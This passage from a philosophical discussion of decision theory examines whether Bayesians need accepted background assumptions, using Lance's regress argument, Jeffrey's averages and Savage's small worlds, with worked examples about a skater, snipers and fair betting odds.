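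Another idea is to add a single column for everything else, so that the table covers every possibility. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, objects that there is often no sensible utility to put in that column. His example is somebody whose decision depends on who wins the Super Bowl. She has a column for each of the 32 teams and would need another for the case in which none of them wins. If none wins because the league cancels the game, the large party she is planning will be a disaster. If none wins because a new team joins during the season and takes the title, enormous public interest will make the party a great success. The party's utility in this column depends on which of these is more likely, and she has no idea.

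The skater would have the same trouble. Suppose she moves 0.001 of her credence from thick ice to a column for "the ice is thick, but something I haven't thought of happens". If skating in that case has a utility of *u*, skating overall is worth 0.899 × 5 + 0.1 × (−20) + 0.001 × *u* = 2.495 + 0.001*u*. She should skate if *u* is above about −3,500 and stay off the lake if it is below. It is hard to see how she could find out which, since the column covers both disasters and strokes of luck that she hasn't thought of.

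Weatherson also argues that someone who never ruled out any possibility would have trouble learning. The usual rule for updating credences requires evidence, and to treat a claim as evidence is to rule out the cases in which it is false. Jeffrey's alternative rule lets a person change her credence in a claim without becoming certain of anything. But Weatherson says he has never had an experience that taught him the exact probability of one claim without also teaching him for sure that some other claim was true.

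### The premise Lance does not argue for

The regress continues only if, for any agent and any finite description of a situation she might be in, some additional sentence would change the utility we ought to infer. Lance assumes this and finds it virtually obvious, but he admits that he does not know how to argue for it and that his argument is much weaker without it.

Lance argues that a theorist cannot avoid the problem by giving each complete possible world its own column, because the columns of a table contain sentences and no language can completely describe a possible world other than the actual one. A theorist could still say, in the abstract, that people should act on the value of each world that might result from their actions, but she could not use this to work out whether anyone should skate. Lance also suspects that the additional sentence may sometimes belong to a richer language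 than the agent's own. For example, a skater in 1700 could not have described a lake contaminated with radioactive waste, though skating on one would have mattered to her.

The premise is plausible for people, who care about many things, but less plausible as a claim about every possible agent. If a chess player cared only about winning a certain game, the sentence "she wins" would settle how much the outcome was worth to her, and no further detail would change that.

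Lance considers what would follow if the premise were false. There would then be a finite, though probably enormous, table for each agent, with descriptions detailed enough to entail the utilities. A Bayesian could in principle say what each agent ought to do without mentioning acceptance. But nobody would or should use such a table. Lance thinks we should prefer a theory that includes acceptance if it recommends similar acts and is much closer to how people reason. This claim is more modest and, like Ross and Schroeder's point about Renzo, shows at most that people need acceptance in practice.

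### Calculating within a background

Lance calls his view "contextually embedded Bayesianism". On this view, an agent tacitly accepts a vast number of claims, and these determine which acts and states of the world are worth considering. Within these limits, she can weigh utilities by credences in the usual way, and Lance thinks such calculations are extremely useful. He expects a similar regress for any theory that derives rational actions from an explicit list of attitudes, so he does not think Bayesians are worse off than their rivals.

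The background affects the rows of a table as well as its columns. In *Knowledge*, Weatherson describes Ragnar, who can walk to work or take the bus. Walking is worth 0 if it rains and 5 if it stays dry, while the bus is worth 3 in the rain and 4 in the dry. If the probability of rain is 0.4, walking has an expected utility of 3 and the bus 3.6, so he should take the bus. But Weatherson lists ten ways this table might misrepresent Ragnar's choice. The utilities or the probabilities might be wrong. The table might omit an option, such as driving, or include one he doesn't have, because the bus company has just cancelled the route. It might omit a state, such as snow, or include dry weather when it is already pouring. It might also combine options or states he ought to separate, such as walking with an umbrella and walking without one, or separate ones he ought to combine. If Ragnar takes the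 bus because 3.6 is more than 3, he takes it for granted that the table has no such mistake that would change the answer.

Lance calls these background claims "provisionally unquestionable". Following Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, he thinks it would be incoherent to claim to doubt them in ordinary situations. People rarely attend to them and may not know they accept them until somebody denies them. Even then, they will probably suspect the other person of only pretending to doubt. But such claims can become open to question. If the police had closed the road to the lake that morning because of a shooting, the skater could no longer ignore the possibility of a sniper.

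Lance says little about when it is rational to give a claim this status or take it away. In his defense, he points out that Bayesians say little about which credences and utilities an agent should start with, so his version of their theory explains as much as theirs. The comparison is fair, but it leaves a lot unexplained. A skater who had heard about the shooting but treated the absence of snipers as beyond question could do the arithmetic correctly and still be killed. To say what she did wrong, we need to know why she should have questioned that assumption.

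The regress argument's conclusion also allows background claims to have a credence of 1. Lance notes that Levi's full beliefs play a similar role, but he prefers acceptance because certainty has well-known problems, such as implying that one should bet everything one owns against a penny. *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* offers a way around some of these problems by making a person's credences depend partly on which possibilities she takes seriously in a given context. On this kind of view, the skater could be certain that there is no sniper while she is thinking about the ice, but less than certain when somebody offers her a bet on whether there is one. But then nobody could work out her credences at the lake without knowing which possibilities she was taking seriously there. In *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, Kim reaches a similar result that also covers utilities.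 Kim argues that because a rational person must identify the possibilities relevant to her decision, the beliefs, desires and preferences that count as rational may change with context.

### Which possibilities can an agent leave out?

Accepting a claim does not by itself justify leaving the cases in which it is false out of a decision table. Lance points out that a person can accept a claim that she thinks is probably false. Suppose a scientist defends a theory because it has more support than any single rival, and the theory implies that the ice is thick. There are many rivals, so her credence that the ice is thick is only 0.4. If she left out the column for thin ice, skating would be worth 5. With it, skating is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−20) = −10, so she should stay off the lake even though she defends the theory.

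Lance therefore treats the provisionally unquestionable claims as only some of the claims a person accepts. He does not think this damages the regress argument, which requires that an agent who rightly leaves a possibility out of her table accepts something in doing so. That can be true even if she accepts many other claims she ought not to rely on at the lake.

In *Knowledge, Bets and Interests*, Weatherson (2012) asks what an agent needs besides credences and utilities. He imagines a professor who presents two bets to a class. One wins $1,000 or loses $200, and the other wins $1,500 or loses $100 in the same circumstances. She expects everyone to see that the second is better. But one student doubts that people reliably pay out on bets of more than $1,000. Another wants to add a column for a vengeful God who is about to end the world and will send anyone who takes the second bet to hell.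 The first student questions a conditional claim about what a winner would receive, and the second questions the unstated premise that there is no such God. Weatherson asks what entitles the professor to ignore these objections.

Weatherson holds that an agent may leave a state out of a decision table if and only if she knows that it does not obtain. In his example, Alice has a casino chip worth $1,000 and is tempted to bet it on 28 at roulette. As it happens, 28 will come up, so a decision table that listed a gain of $1,000 for betting and no gain for keeping the chip would be accurate. But her chance of winning is only 1 in 38, so the bet has an expected value of (1/38) × $1,000 + (37/38) × (−$1,000), a loss of about $947. Weatherson concludes that Alice can't rely on the decision table, even though it is accurate, because she doesn't know that it is.

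Weatherson's rule is stricter than Lance's view in at least one respect. Suppose there is a sniper in the woods, but nobody has any reason to suspect it. The skater doesn't know that the woods are empty, because they aren't, so Weatherson's rule doesn't allow her to leave the sniper out of her decision table. Lance could say that she is entitled to leave the sniper out, because nobody is in a position to raise a legitimate challenge. His answer fits better with the judgment that a decision can be reasonable given the information the person had, even if it turns out terribly.

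In *Against Weatherson on How to Frame a Decision Problem*, Blackson (2016) argues that even knowing an outcome won't happen does not always justify leaving it out of the table. He imagines two drugs that relieve a minor complaint equally well. Both occasionally kill people, but drug B does so much less often than drug A. Suppose relief is worth 1 and death −10,000, and that drug A kills one patient in 100,000 and drug B one in ten million. A patient might know that neither drug will kill her. But if she leaves death out of her table, both drugs are worth 1 and she has no reason to prefer either. If she includes it, drug A is worth about 0.9 and drug B about 0.999, so she should take drug B, which seems the obvious choice.

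Weatherson holds that what a person knows depends partly on what she is trying to decide, so he can reply that the patient does not know that drug A is harmless while she is comparing it with drug B. Lance would need to say something similar about the claims she treats as unquestionable. If drug A were the only one available, and doing nothing were worth 0, she could ignore the risk of death and still choose correctly, because taking the drug is better than doing nothing whether it is worth 1 or 0.9.

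## Can Bayesians do without accepted background assumptions?

Few philosophers have replied to Lance in print. The main objections he answers came from Kaplan, Maher and Armendt, Bayesians who commented on his drafts. The strongest is Armendt's suggestion that the utility of skating on thick ice might already be an average that takes the chance of a shooting into account. Richard Jeffrey had built a decision theory out of such averages.

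### Jeffrey's averages

Jeffrey set out this theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Savage assigned probabilities to states of the world and treated acts as functions from states to consequences, whereas Jeffrey assigned both probabilities and values to propositions (Skyrms 1990). So "I skate", "the ice is thick" and "I skate and the ice is thick" each have a credence and a utility. Jeffrey called a proposition's utility its desirability.

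The desirability of a proposition is the average utility of the possible worlds in which it is true. Each world counts in proportion to the agent's credence that it is the actual one, given that the proposition is true. In symbols,

Des(A) = Σ Cr(w | A) × U(w)

where the sum covers every world w in which A is true. It follows that if X and Y cannot both be true, then

Des(X or Y) = [Cr(X) × Des(X) + Cr(Y) × Des(Y)] / [Cr(X) + Cr(Y)]

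Let X be "I skate on thick ice and there is no sniper" and Y be "I skate on thick ice and there is a sniper". Then "X or Y" means "I skate on thick ice". Its desirability is the average Armendt had in mind, about 4.0 for the less worried skater and −5.0 for the more worried one. So the utility of 5 that the two skaters share is for skating on thick ice when nobody shoots them, not for skating on thick ice in general.

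| | Credence in a sniper 0.0001 | Credence in a sniper 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of skating on thick ice | 4.0 | −5.0 |
| Utility of skating, from columns for thick and thin ice | 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × (−20) = 1.6 | 0.9 × (−5.0) + 0.1 × (−20) = −6.5 |
| Utility of skating, with thick ice divided into "sniper" and "no sniper" | 0.89991 × 5 + 0.00009 × (−10,000) + 0.1 × (−20) = 1.6 | 0.8991 × 5 + 0.0009 × (−10,000) + 0.1 × (−20) = −6.5 |

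The extra column makes no difference to either skater, and this is no accident. Jeffrey calculates the utility of an act as

Des(A) = Cr(S₁ | A) × Des(A and S₁) + Cr(S₂ | A) × Des(A and S₂) + …

Suppose the agent divides S₁ into two narrower states. Their credences add up to her credence in S₁, and the desirability of "A and S₁" is the weighted average of the two narrower desirabilities, so the two new terms add up to the old one. Decision theorists call this property partition invariance, where a partition is a set of states that covers every possibility without overlapping.

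It also handles whether the sniper's gun is loaded. If the more worried skater has a credence of only 0.2 that it would be, then meeting a sniper on thick ice is worth 0.2 × (−10,000) + 0.8 × 5 = −1,996 to her, not −10,000, and skating on thick ice is worth about 3.0. With 3.0 in the cell for thick ice, a table that leaves out both the gun and the sniper gives the same 0.7 for skating as the larger table.

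A skater could allow for a sniper and still have a utility of exactly 5 for skating on thick ice. If her credence in a sniper is 0.0001, she would have to value an afternoon's skating without a shooting at about 6, and a skater whose credence is 0.001 would have to value it at about 15. They disagree about the sniper and about how enjoyable skating is, but for both, skating has an expected utility of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−20) = 2.5, so both should skate. Lance needs two agents who fit the same description but ought to do different things. If the description gives their utilities in Jeffrey's sense, these two skaters fit it and ought to do the same thing.

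In replying to Armendt, Lance assumes that the skater has an opinion about whether her average is the right one. But she can have the average without any such opinion, because it depends on her credences and on her utilities for narrower possibilities. Similarly, a household's average weekly spending depends on what it spent each week, even if nobody has ever worked out the average.

Armendt also suggested that an agent might simply assign a utility to an act in a given state, without inferring it from anything. Lance replies that assigning a utility of $100 seems to be the same as judging the outcome to be as valuable as a $100 gift, and that a judgment commits the person who makes it. He imagines someone who thinks a sniper is quite likely, assigns a high utility to skating on thick ice anyway, and skates. She maximises expected utility by her own figures, but she is plainly irrational.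 Lance thinks this is because, unlike the rest of us, she doesn't accept that there is no sniper.

Jeffrey's theory explains her mistake without appealing to acceptance. If her credence in a sniper is 0.5 and her other utilities are unchanged, skating on thick ice should be worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−10,000) = −4,997.5 to her, so a utility of 5 does not fit her credences. Lance's case is stronger for judgments. If the skater tells a friend that skating is worth $100 to her, the friend can ask why. But this concerns what she owes her friend in conversation, and her credences and utilities may determine what she should do whether or not they talk.

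### What a short description leaves open

Suppose a theorist asks the more worried skater how much she values skating on thick ice. The skater pictures an ordinary afternoon and says 5. The theorist combines this with her credence of 0.9 in thick ice and concludes that she should skate. That is wrong, because her average was −5.0, and the theorist could not have discovered the mistake from the numbers in the table.

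A person's complete credences and utilities may well determine what she should do. A short list of them does so only if the utilities on the list are true averages, and anyone who relies on the list has to assume that those utilities omit nothing relevant. Lance wants a theory that somebody could apply to an agent from a finite description. His argument shows that applying such a theory involves an assumption of this kind, but not that the agent's attitudes fail to determine on their own what she should do.

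People do calculate with figures that summarise more possibilities than they could list. A chess player can't follow every line of play to the end, but she can look four moves ahead and rate the resulting position at 0.6, where a win is 1 and a loss 0. She can then use this figure to choose a move without knowing which games it averages over. The economist Peter Hammond allows an agent to cut a decision tree short and attach her own evaluations to some of the points where she stops, in place of final consequences. He argues that an extended form of Bayesian rationality is still possible.

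### Savage's small and grand worlds

Savage considered incomplete tables when he first developed his theory. Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) recounts that he summed up his approach in the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposing view in "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Looking before every leap would mean choosing a plan for one's whole life, using a table that covered everything that could ever matter. Savage called the subject of such a table the "grand world". He admitted that nobody could plan even a picnic or play a game of chess this way. In practice, people use "small worlds", simplified decision problems with only a few states.

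The skater's original table describes a small world. In the grand world, skating on thick ice is a gamble with countless possible results, and the table represents it correctly if the number in its cell is what the whole gamble is worth to her.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that Savage meant his theory only for small worlds, and that modern Bayesians have ignored this. Savage wrote that using it elsewhere would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". Binmore's explanation is that Savage's axioms only require a person's decisions to be consistent with each other. To use them well, she must first compare her snap judgments and revise the ones that conflict. Savage did this himself in Paris when his answers to some questions from the economist Maurice Allais conflicted, changing them until they were consistent.

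In a small enough world, a person can check in advance how she would respond to any information she might receive. In a large world she can't, so she will probably think carefully about likely events and very little about unlikely ones. If one of the unlikely events happens, Binmore thinks she would be foolish not to think again, even if her new credences differ from those the usual updating rule would give her.

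If Binmore is right, a Bayesian calculation comes after a good deal of thinking that the theory doesn't describe. This is close to Lance's view that people calculate within a background they have not calculated. But what Binmore finds missing from the formal theory is the process of making one's judgments consistent, which isn't acceptance in Lance's sense because it doesn't require undertaking to defend those judgments. Savage, for example, could have revised his answers to Allais in private.

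The theory also doesn't help much with choosing a small world. *Towards a theory of small worlds* attributes this to the Bayesian axioms, which imply that all of an agent's attitudes are already coherent. For such an agent, any correct table gives the same answer, so it hardly matters which one she uses. In *Metareasoning and the problem of small worlds*, Laskey and Lehner (1994) treat building and revising a small world as a decision in its own right. But a person who used another table to make that decision would face the same endless series of calculations as Renzo on his way to the DVD shop.

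### When is a small world good enough?

The philosopher James Joyce (1999) says that one of the main problems with Savage's representation theorem is that it cannot handle small-world decisions. The theorem proves that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) reports that Joyce also made this complaint about David Lewis's version of causal decision theory.

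The student in the earlier example was wrong to use "will pass" and "won't pass" as his states when deciding whether to study. Jeffrey's formula lets him use them, because it weights each state by his credence in it given the act. Suppose passing has a utility of 10, studying lowers his utility by 2, and he is 0.9 confident of passing if he studies and 0.4 if he doesn't. Studying is then worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7 and not studying is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so he should study.

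But these weights can also mislead. *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (Pollock 2003) discusses a case in which smoking is pleasant and harmless, but a gene makes people want to smoke and predisposes them to cancer. Smoking gives a person evidence that she has the gene, so under a formula with these weights she should not smoke, although abstaining would not protect her. Causal decision theorists instead use probabilities that reflect what an act would cause. Lewis used states that specify in full detail how everything the agent cares about depends on what she does. Joyce objected that people cannot even entertain such detailed states, and developed a causal theory that is partition-invariant, as Jeffrey's theory is.

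The skater's choice doesn't depend on this dispute, because skating neither attracts snipers nor is evidence of them. But the averaging reply does require partition invariance, since otherwise a coarse table might give a different answer from a fine one. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt describes a man deciding between Damascus and Aleppo who uses states that he takes to be "sufficiently specific given his interests". If the man's theory is not partition-invariant, his answer may depend on whether the states are specific enough, and Lance could fairly say that the man is accepting an assumption that they are.

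In a partition-invariant theory, a small-world decision is as good as a grand-world one if each cell contains the average of the corresponding cells in the larger table. The averages need not be exact. With the other figures in the skater's table, skating is better than staying at home whenever skating on thick ice is worth more than about 1.1. She can therefore stop thinking and skate if she can't tell whether it is worth 3 or 4 to her, but she should think some more if it could be worth either 4 or −5.

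More thought would always be worthwhile if it were free and worked like evidence. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) cites I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free evidence can't reduce a rational agent's expected utility, and extends Jeffrey's framework to agents who also refine their values. But thinking takes the skater time, so she has to stop at some point.

An agent can safely ignore some details however much time she has. In the smoking case, once we know whether a person has the gene, whether her parents had it makes no difference to her chance of cancer. Pollock proves that an agent who considers only the facts that make a difference gets the same causal probabilities as one who considers complete descriptions of the world up to the time of the act. But he takes as given in the proof which facts make a difference. An agent who has to work this out cannot compare her short list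 with a complete description, because she doesn't have one.

### Being certain of the background

A Bayesian could instead give the skater a credence of 1 that there is no sniper, an alternative that Lance's conclusion leaves open. Skating on thick ice is then worth exactly 1 × 5 + 0 × (−10,000) = 5, and adding columns for the sniper and his gun would not change that value.

An agent can reasonably ignore events she takes to be impossible. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts it as an advantage of Jeffrey's framework over Savage's that it lets her do so. But the skater knows that snipers are possible. Suppose she is certain that there is no sniper, and the police then close the road to the lake. The usual rule for updating will keep her certain, so she will walk around the barrier and skate.

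A skater with a credence of 0.0001 in a sniper does better. Suppose she thinks the police would have a 0.9 chance of closing the road if there were a sniper and a 0.001 chance if there were not. After seeing the barrier, her credence in a sniper should be

(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001)

or about 0.08. Skating on thick ice is now worth about −820 to her, so she should go home.

A credence of 1 stops Lance's regress without any attitude other than credence. But Bayesians who use Jeffrey's averages don't need it, and it prevents the skater from learning about the danger.

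### Newton and the planets

Kaplan and Maher proposed that the skater might leave the sniper out deliberately, to keep the calculation simple. Maher compared this with how Isaac Newton calculated the motions of the planets. Newton left out some forces because he thought they would make no substantial difference to the results, and he did not have to believe these forces were absent. Similarly, the skater can use the simple table while thinking there might be a sniper.

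Lance answers that she then accepts a different claim, that her table includes everything that makes a practical difference. If somebody gives her plausible grounds for thinking that it doesn't, she is irrational to keep using the table while refusing to say why it is good enough.

Kaplan and Maher's proposal still makes some progress, because the claim that the table is good enough is much weaker than the claim that there is no sniper. With these utilities, the simple table gives the right answer to anyone whose credence in a sniper is below about 1 in 2,600. A skater whose credence is 1 in 10,000 can rely on it and still take out life insurance in case she is shot. If getting shot had a utility of −1,000,000 instead of −10,000, the limit would be about 1 in 257,000, and she could no longer rely on the table.

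*Partial preferences and models* makes a similar point about deciding how fast to walk or run. Sweden's GDP and the position of the Voyager 2 space probe are irrelevant to this decision as long as they stay within a reasonable range, but they would matter if the GDP suddenly dropped to zero or the probe were about to hit the author on the head. A person who ignores them is therefore relying on some expectations about the world that she may never have thought about.

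Lance is right that a person who calculates explicitly and faces a reasonable challenge owes her critics an answer. But the skater may never have drawn up a table. If skating is the better option given her averages, it is better whether or not she has a view about how many columns a table should have. A stubborn person might also lose the argument about her table and go skating anyway, so predicting what the skater will do requires different information.

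The comparison with Newton is also limited to possibilities that someone has thought of. Newton could judge the size of a force he knew about and decide to ignore it. But he couldn't judge how much it would matter if velocities near the speed of light didn't simply add up, because nobody had thought of that possibility. As Binmore remarks, nobody would say that Newton should have explored it. Likewise, the skater can judge the risk of a sniper, but not the risk of a danger that has never occurred to anybody.

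### Assumptions that belong to the theorist

Perhaps the theorist can make the assumption instead of the skater. The theorist could say that skating is rational for anyone to whom the simple table applies, and that the table applies to anyone whose complete credences and utilities make it a good approximation. The skater need not accept that it is a good approximation, or even know what a decision table is.

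Lance objects that no finite amount of information about an actual person would be enough for the theorist to tell whether the table applied to her. He doesn't think "use this table for the people it suits" counts as a theory. He assumed from the start that a decision theory should explain which agents it covers.

This standard seems too demanding. An engineer might set a weight limit of ten tonnes for a bridge on condition that it has no hidden cracks. No finite inspection could rule out every crack, but the limit is correct if the condition holds, and lorry drivers find it useful. The theorist's condition is also quite definite. The table's advice is right for any skater who shares its other figures and values skating on thick ice at more than about 1.1, and wrong for one who values it at −5.0, even if the theorist never learns which kind of skater she is advising. She could find out without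 listing all of the skater's credences, by asking the skater to compare skating on thick ice, with all its risks, to something whose value to the skater they both already know.

The engineer does take it for granted that the bridge is sound, and if it collapses, people will ask her why. A theorist who advises the skater to go is in the same position. But the theorist can accept an assumption about the skater without the skater accepting anything, so Bayesians can leave acceptance out of their account of the agent. This doesn't help a person who is working out for herself whether to skate. She has to choose a number for each cell, and by relying on these numbers she accepts the theorist's assumption herself.

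### Could more information always matter?

A Bayesian might instead reject Lance's premise that some further sentence would always change the utility we should infer. The chess player who cares only about winning is one exception, and a simple robot could be another. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a hypothetical robot with credences and utilities for 50 independent propositions. These propositions can be true or false in 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a quadrillion. But if the robot ultimately cares about only 20 of them, its utilities depend on only 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. If the value of each combination is also the sum of the values of its parts, 40 numbers are enough, two for each proposition. Once a description covers all 20 propositions, no further sentence can change how much the robot values the outcome.

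Lewis defined a kind of state with a similar property. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that he called a partition "rich" if adding a full account of how outcomes depend on the agent's acts would not change the value of any act in any of its states. But such states may be too detailed for human beings to think about, as Joyce said of the states in Lewis's own theory.

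A complete table can be of little use even when one exists, as in chess. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that either White has a strategy that guarantees a win, or Black has one, or each player can force a draw. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that if two ideal Bayesians cared only about winning, then before the first move either they would agree to a draw or one of them would resign. Human players can't work out the result in advance, so they have to play the game.

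Even if Lance's premise is true of human beings, Bayesians who use Jeffrey's averages can accept it. If the less worried skater learned that there was no sniper, her utility for skating on thick ice would rise from 4.0 to 5. If she learned that there was a sniper who was sure to shoot her, it would fall to −10,000. Her original figure was the average of these two utilities, weighted by how likely she thought each case was. It was therefore not a mistake, and it did not depend on assuming that she would never learn about a sniper.

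The average includes only possibilities she has some attitude about. The skater in 1700 had no credence about radioactive waste, so the possibility of it did not affect her utility for skating. This doesn't give Lance a case in which two skaters with the same attitudes ought to act differently, since neither could have taken the waste into account. But if somebody had explained radioactivity to them, they could not have worked out from their existing credences how worried to be.

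## Do credences themselves rest on commitments?

Bayesians who answer Lance with Jeffrey's averages take an agent's credences as given and work out what follows from them. Lance and Isaac Levi have each argued that having a credence already involves a commitment. Lance thinks that a credence that can justify an action is itself an accepted claim. Levi denies that credences are claims, but he thinks that a person's full beliefs, together with a rule she has committed herself to, determine what her credences should be.

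### Credences as claims about fair odds

On Lance's view, to have a credence of *n* in a claim is to accept that risking *n* to win 1 − *n* is a fair bet on it. A woman with a credence of 0.75 in rain accepts that it is fair to risk 75 cents to win 25 cents if it rains. As with anything else she accepts, she commits herself to defending this against reasonable challenges. If she can defend it, she is entitled to bet on rain at those odds or better, and nobody can call her bet irrational without disputing her claim about the odds.

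The case of George, who still has a credence of 0.5 in heads after seeing 100,000 heads in a row, shows why Lance wants this. When George bets on tails at even odds, his friends will tell him that those odds are nowhere near fair. The argument about whether he acted reasonably then becomes an ordinary argument about whether it is true that the odds are fair. Rudner similarly argued that Jeffrey's scientist accepts a claim when she reports a probability, and Lance extends this point to every credence that someone uses to justify an action.

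George's friends might add that if the probability of heads is still 0.5, he has no particular reason to expect the sun to rise tomorrow, since there is less evidence that the sun is constant than that this coin is. They have put George's 0.5 into the "if" part of a conditional, where a claim fits easily and a bare degree of confidence does not. People also assign probabilities to probabilities. In another of Lance's examples, Jane has bought a penny from a crooked gambler and doesn't know which of two coins it is. One is fair and the other has a 0.9 probability of landing heads. She is 0.4 confident that she has the fair coin and 0.6 confident that she has the other, so her credence in heads should be

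0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74

and she should regard odds of nearly 3 to 1 as fair. Lance finds this calculation easiest to understand if the probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 belong to claims, because only claims can be more or less probable.

A Bayesian could say instead that Jane has two kinds of attitude, a bare credence in heads and some opinions about what that credence ought to be. Lance admits that this view is consistent. But it needs extra principles to connect the two, since the laws of probability alone allow Jane to hold these opinions about her coin and still have a credence of 0.2 in heads. He thinks it is simpler to have one attitude that serves as both.

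This appeal to simplicity is weaker than Lance's regress argument, because he keeps two attitudes himself. He recognises that people have dispositions to bet, which he calls "dispositional probabilities", and distinguishes them from the odds they accept as fair. A compulsive gambler may take bets that he admits are unfair. We need to know his dispositions to predict his bets, and the odds he accepts to criticise them. Lance and the Bayesian disagree about which of these a theory of rational choice should start from.

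Lance's view also changes what the laws of probability require of people. Suppose a grandmaster is 0.99 confident about the rules of chess and the position of the pieces in front of her, and 0.9 confident that White can force a win. In fact, Black can force a win by a very complicated manoeuvre that nobody has found. The rules and the position therefore entail that White has no forced win, and the laws of probability require her credence in one to be at most 0.01. But she would be irrational to adopt such a low credence when everything she knows favours White. Lance concludes that the laws give other people grounds for criticism, and that she has to change her mind once somebody shows her the winning line for Black.

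### What would such a claim be about?

Maher saw a difficulty in treating credences as beliefs about probability. If the probability is objective, a person's credence often differs from what she believes the probability to be. She may be sure that the present state of the atmosphere settles whether it will rain tomorrow, so that the objective probability of rain is 0 or 1, and still have a credence of 0.7 in rain. But if the probability is only her degree of confidence, her belief is about herself. George's belief that he is 0.5 confident of tails would be true, and his friends would have nothing to dispute.

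Lance replies that there is a third kind of probability, and compares it to the law. Legal restrictions don't exist independently of people, but a lawyer who says that a contract is binding isn't reporting her feelings. She has to cite statutes and argue by methods that other lawyers recognise. A person who says that certain odds are fair likewise has to show that the available evidence supports them, by appealing to considerations such as simplicity and fit with the data. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that relations of evidential support exist objectively, whatever people's practices are. Lance disagrees, but points out that his argument would work just as well if Carnap were right.

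Several philosophers have since defended similar views. Moon and Jackson (2020), in *Credence*, treat credences as a kind of belief, with the degree as part of what a person believes. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, identify credences with beliefs about "evidential probability", the degree to which evidence supports a claim. They imagine someone tossing a fair coin to decide whether the next toss will use a double-headed or a double-tailed coin. Once the first coin has landed, the objective probability of heads on the second toss is 0 or 1, and people might have any credence in heads. But the evidential probability of heads is 1/2 for someone who knows the arrangement and hasn't seen the first result.

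If credences are beliefs about evidence, it is not obvious how people with different evidence can disagree. Suppose one forecaster says that rain has a probability of 0.7, another says 0.2, and each is right about what her own evidence supports. Buchanan and Dogramaci answer that "the probability of rain is 0.7" is not about any particular person's evidence. On their view, whoever assesses the claim should call it true if it matches what her own total evidence supports, so nobody should call both forecasters' claims true.

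Jackson later rejected the belief-first view in *Why Credences Are Not Beliefs* (2021). Schwarz raises a newer objection in *Are credences beliefs about probability?* He asks us to imagine an agent who bets on a claim and says she is confident of it, but judges that the evidence gives it a low probability. If her credence just were her belief about the evidence, this description would make no sense, yet we can understand it. Schwarz has argued elsewhere that such an agent can even be rational, but his objection doesn't depend on that. Carnap thought that a person's credence in a claim should ideally equal the support her evidence gives it, but Schwarz points out that this is a view about what credences ought to be, not what they are.

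Lance can agree that the description makes sense, because he separates a person's dispositions to bet from the odds she accepts as fair. He would add that this agent's dispositions don't match the odds she accepts, so she has to change one or the other. Schwarz also objects that if beliefs about probability are the only beliefs that guide action, all of a person's other beliefs are idle. Bayesians said the same about acceptance in general, and Lance answers with the regress argument. If that argument works, Jane's claim about her odds can guide her only along with other claims she takes for granted, such as that the gambler will pay up.

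### Amy's package

Olsson's *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* quotes Levi's argument against treating credences as claims about objective probability. Suppose a man can't decide whether the objective probability of a hypothesis is 0.4 or 0.6. If his credence that it is 0.4 is *y*, his credence in the hypothesis should be 0.4*y* + 0.6(1 − *y*), which lies strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 unless *y* is 0 or 1. If having this credence meant believing that the objective probability has this value, he would believe that it is neither 0.4 nor 0.6, which contradicts the assumption that he is undecided between them.

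Jane seems to be in the same position, since she is sure that the probability of heads is either 0.5 or 0.9, yet arrives at 0.74. Lance invites the objection by calling all three figures "rational" probabilities. He can avoid it by saying that 0.5 and 0.9 describe the two coins, while 0.74 gives the fair odds for someone who doesn't know which coin she has.

That reply does not work when a person is unsure what her evidence supports. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) fills in the details of such a case from Jason Konek. Amy knows that her package was delivered if and only if the last digit of the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3. She also knows that a prime this large must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Arithmetic determines which, so she knows that her evidence supports delivery either completely or not at all. But she hasn't done the calculation, and her credence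 that the package was delivered is 0.5. She can't believe that the evidential probability is 0.5, because she is certain that it is either 0 or 1.

Lennertz replies that Amy can accept that the probability is 0.5 without believing it. He means acceptance in Bratman's sense, where a person takes a claim for granted in a particular context. He compares her to Zelda, who is working out a tip to split among five people. Zelda's calculations keep giving either $45 or $55, and her parking meter is running out. She accepts that the tip is $50 and asks everyone for $10, though she is sure that $50 is wrong. In the same way, Amy can accept a probability of 0.5 while she decides whether to bother her neighbour about the package. Lennertz thinks we could either call this acceptance a credence or say that Amy has no credence of 0.5 and only acts like someone who does. He suspects the second option may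 be better.

Lance can't borrow this reply unchanged, because for him accepting a claim means undertaking to defend it as true, and Amy would deny that her evidence supports delivery to degree 0.5. But he can say that even odds are fair for a person in her position, as 0.9 was reasonable for the grandmaster. Amy could defend that claim until somebody pointed out that the last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6. This power ends in 2, so the prime ends in 1 and the package was delivered. She would then have to give up her even odds, although she had all the evidence from the start. So for Lance, fair odds depend on how much reasoning we can expect of a person as well as on her evidence.

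### Levi's two components

Levi concludes that credences are neither true nor false, which rules out identifying them with accepted claims. But he thinks they depend on commitments. Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, describes a person's opinions at a given time by two things. The first is *K*, her full beliefs, which include everything that follows from them. The second is *C*, her confirmational commitment, a rule that assigns credences to each set of full beliefs she might have. Her credences *B* should then be

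B = C(K)

Levi calls a claim a serious possibility for a person if it is consistent with her full beliefs. A skater who fully believes that the woods are empty can see that a sniper there is logically possible, but this is not a serious possibility for her, so her decision table has no column for it.

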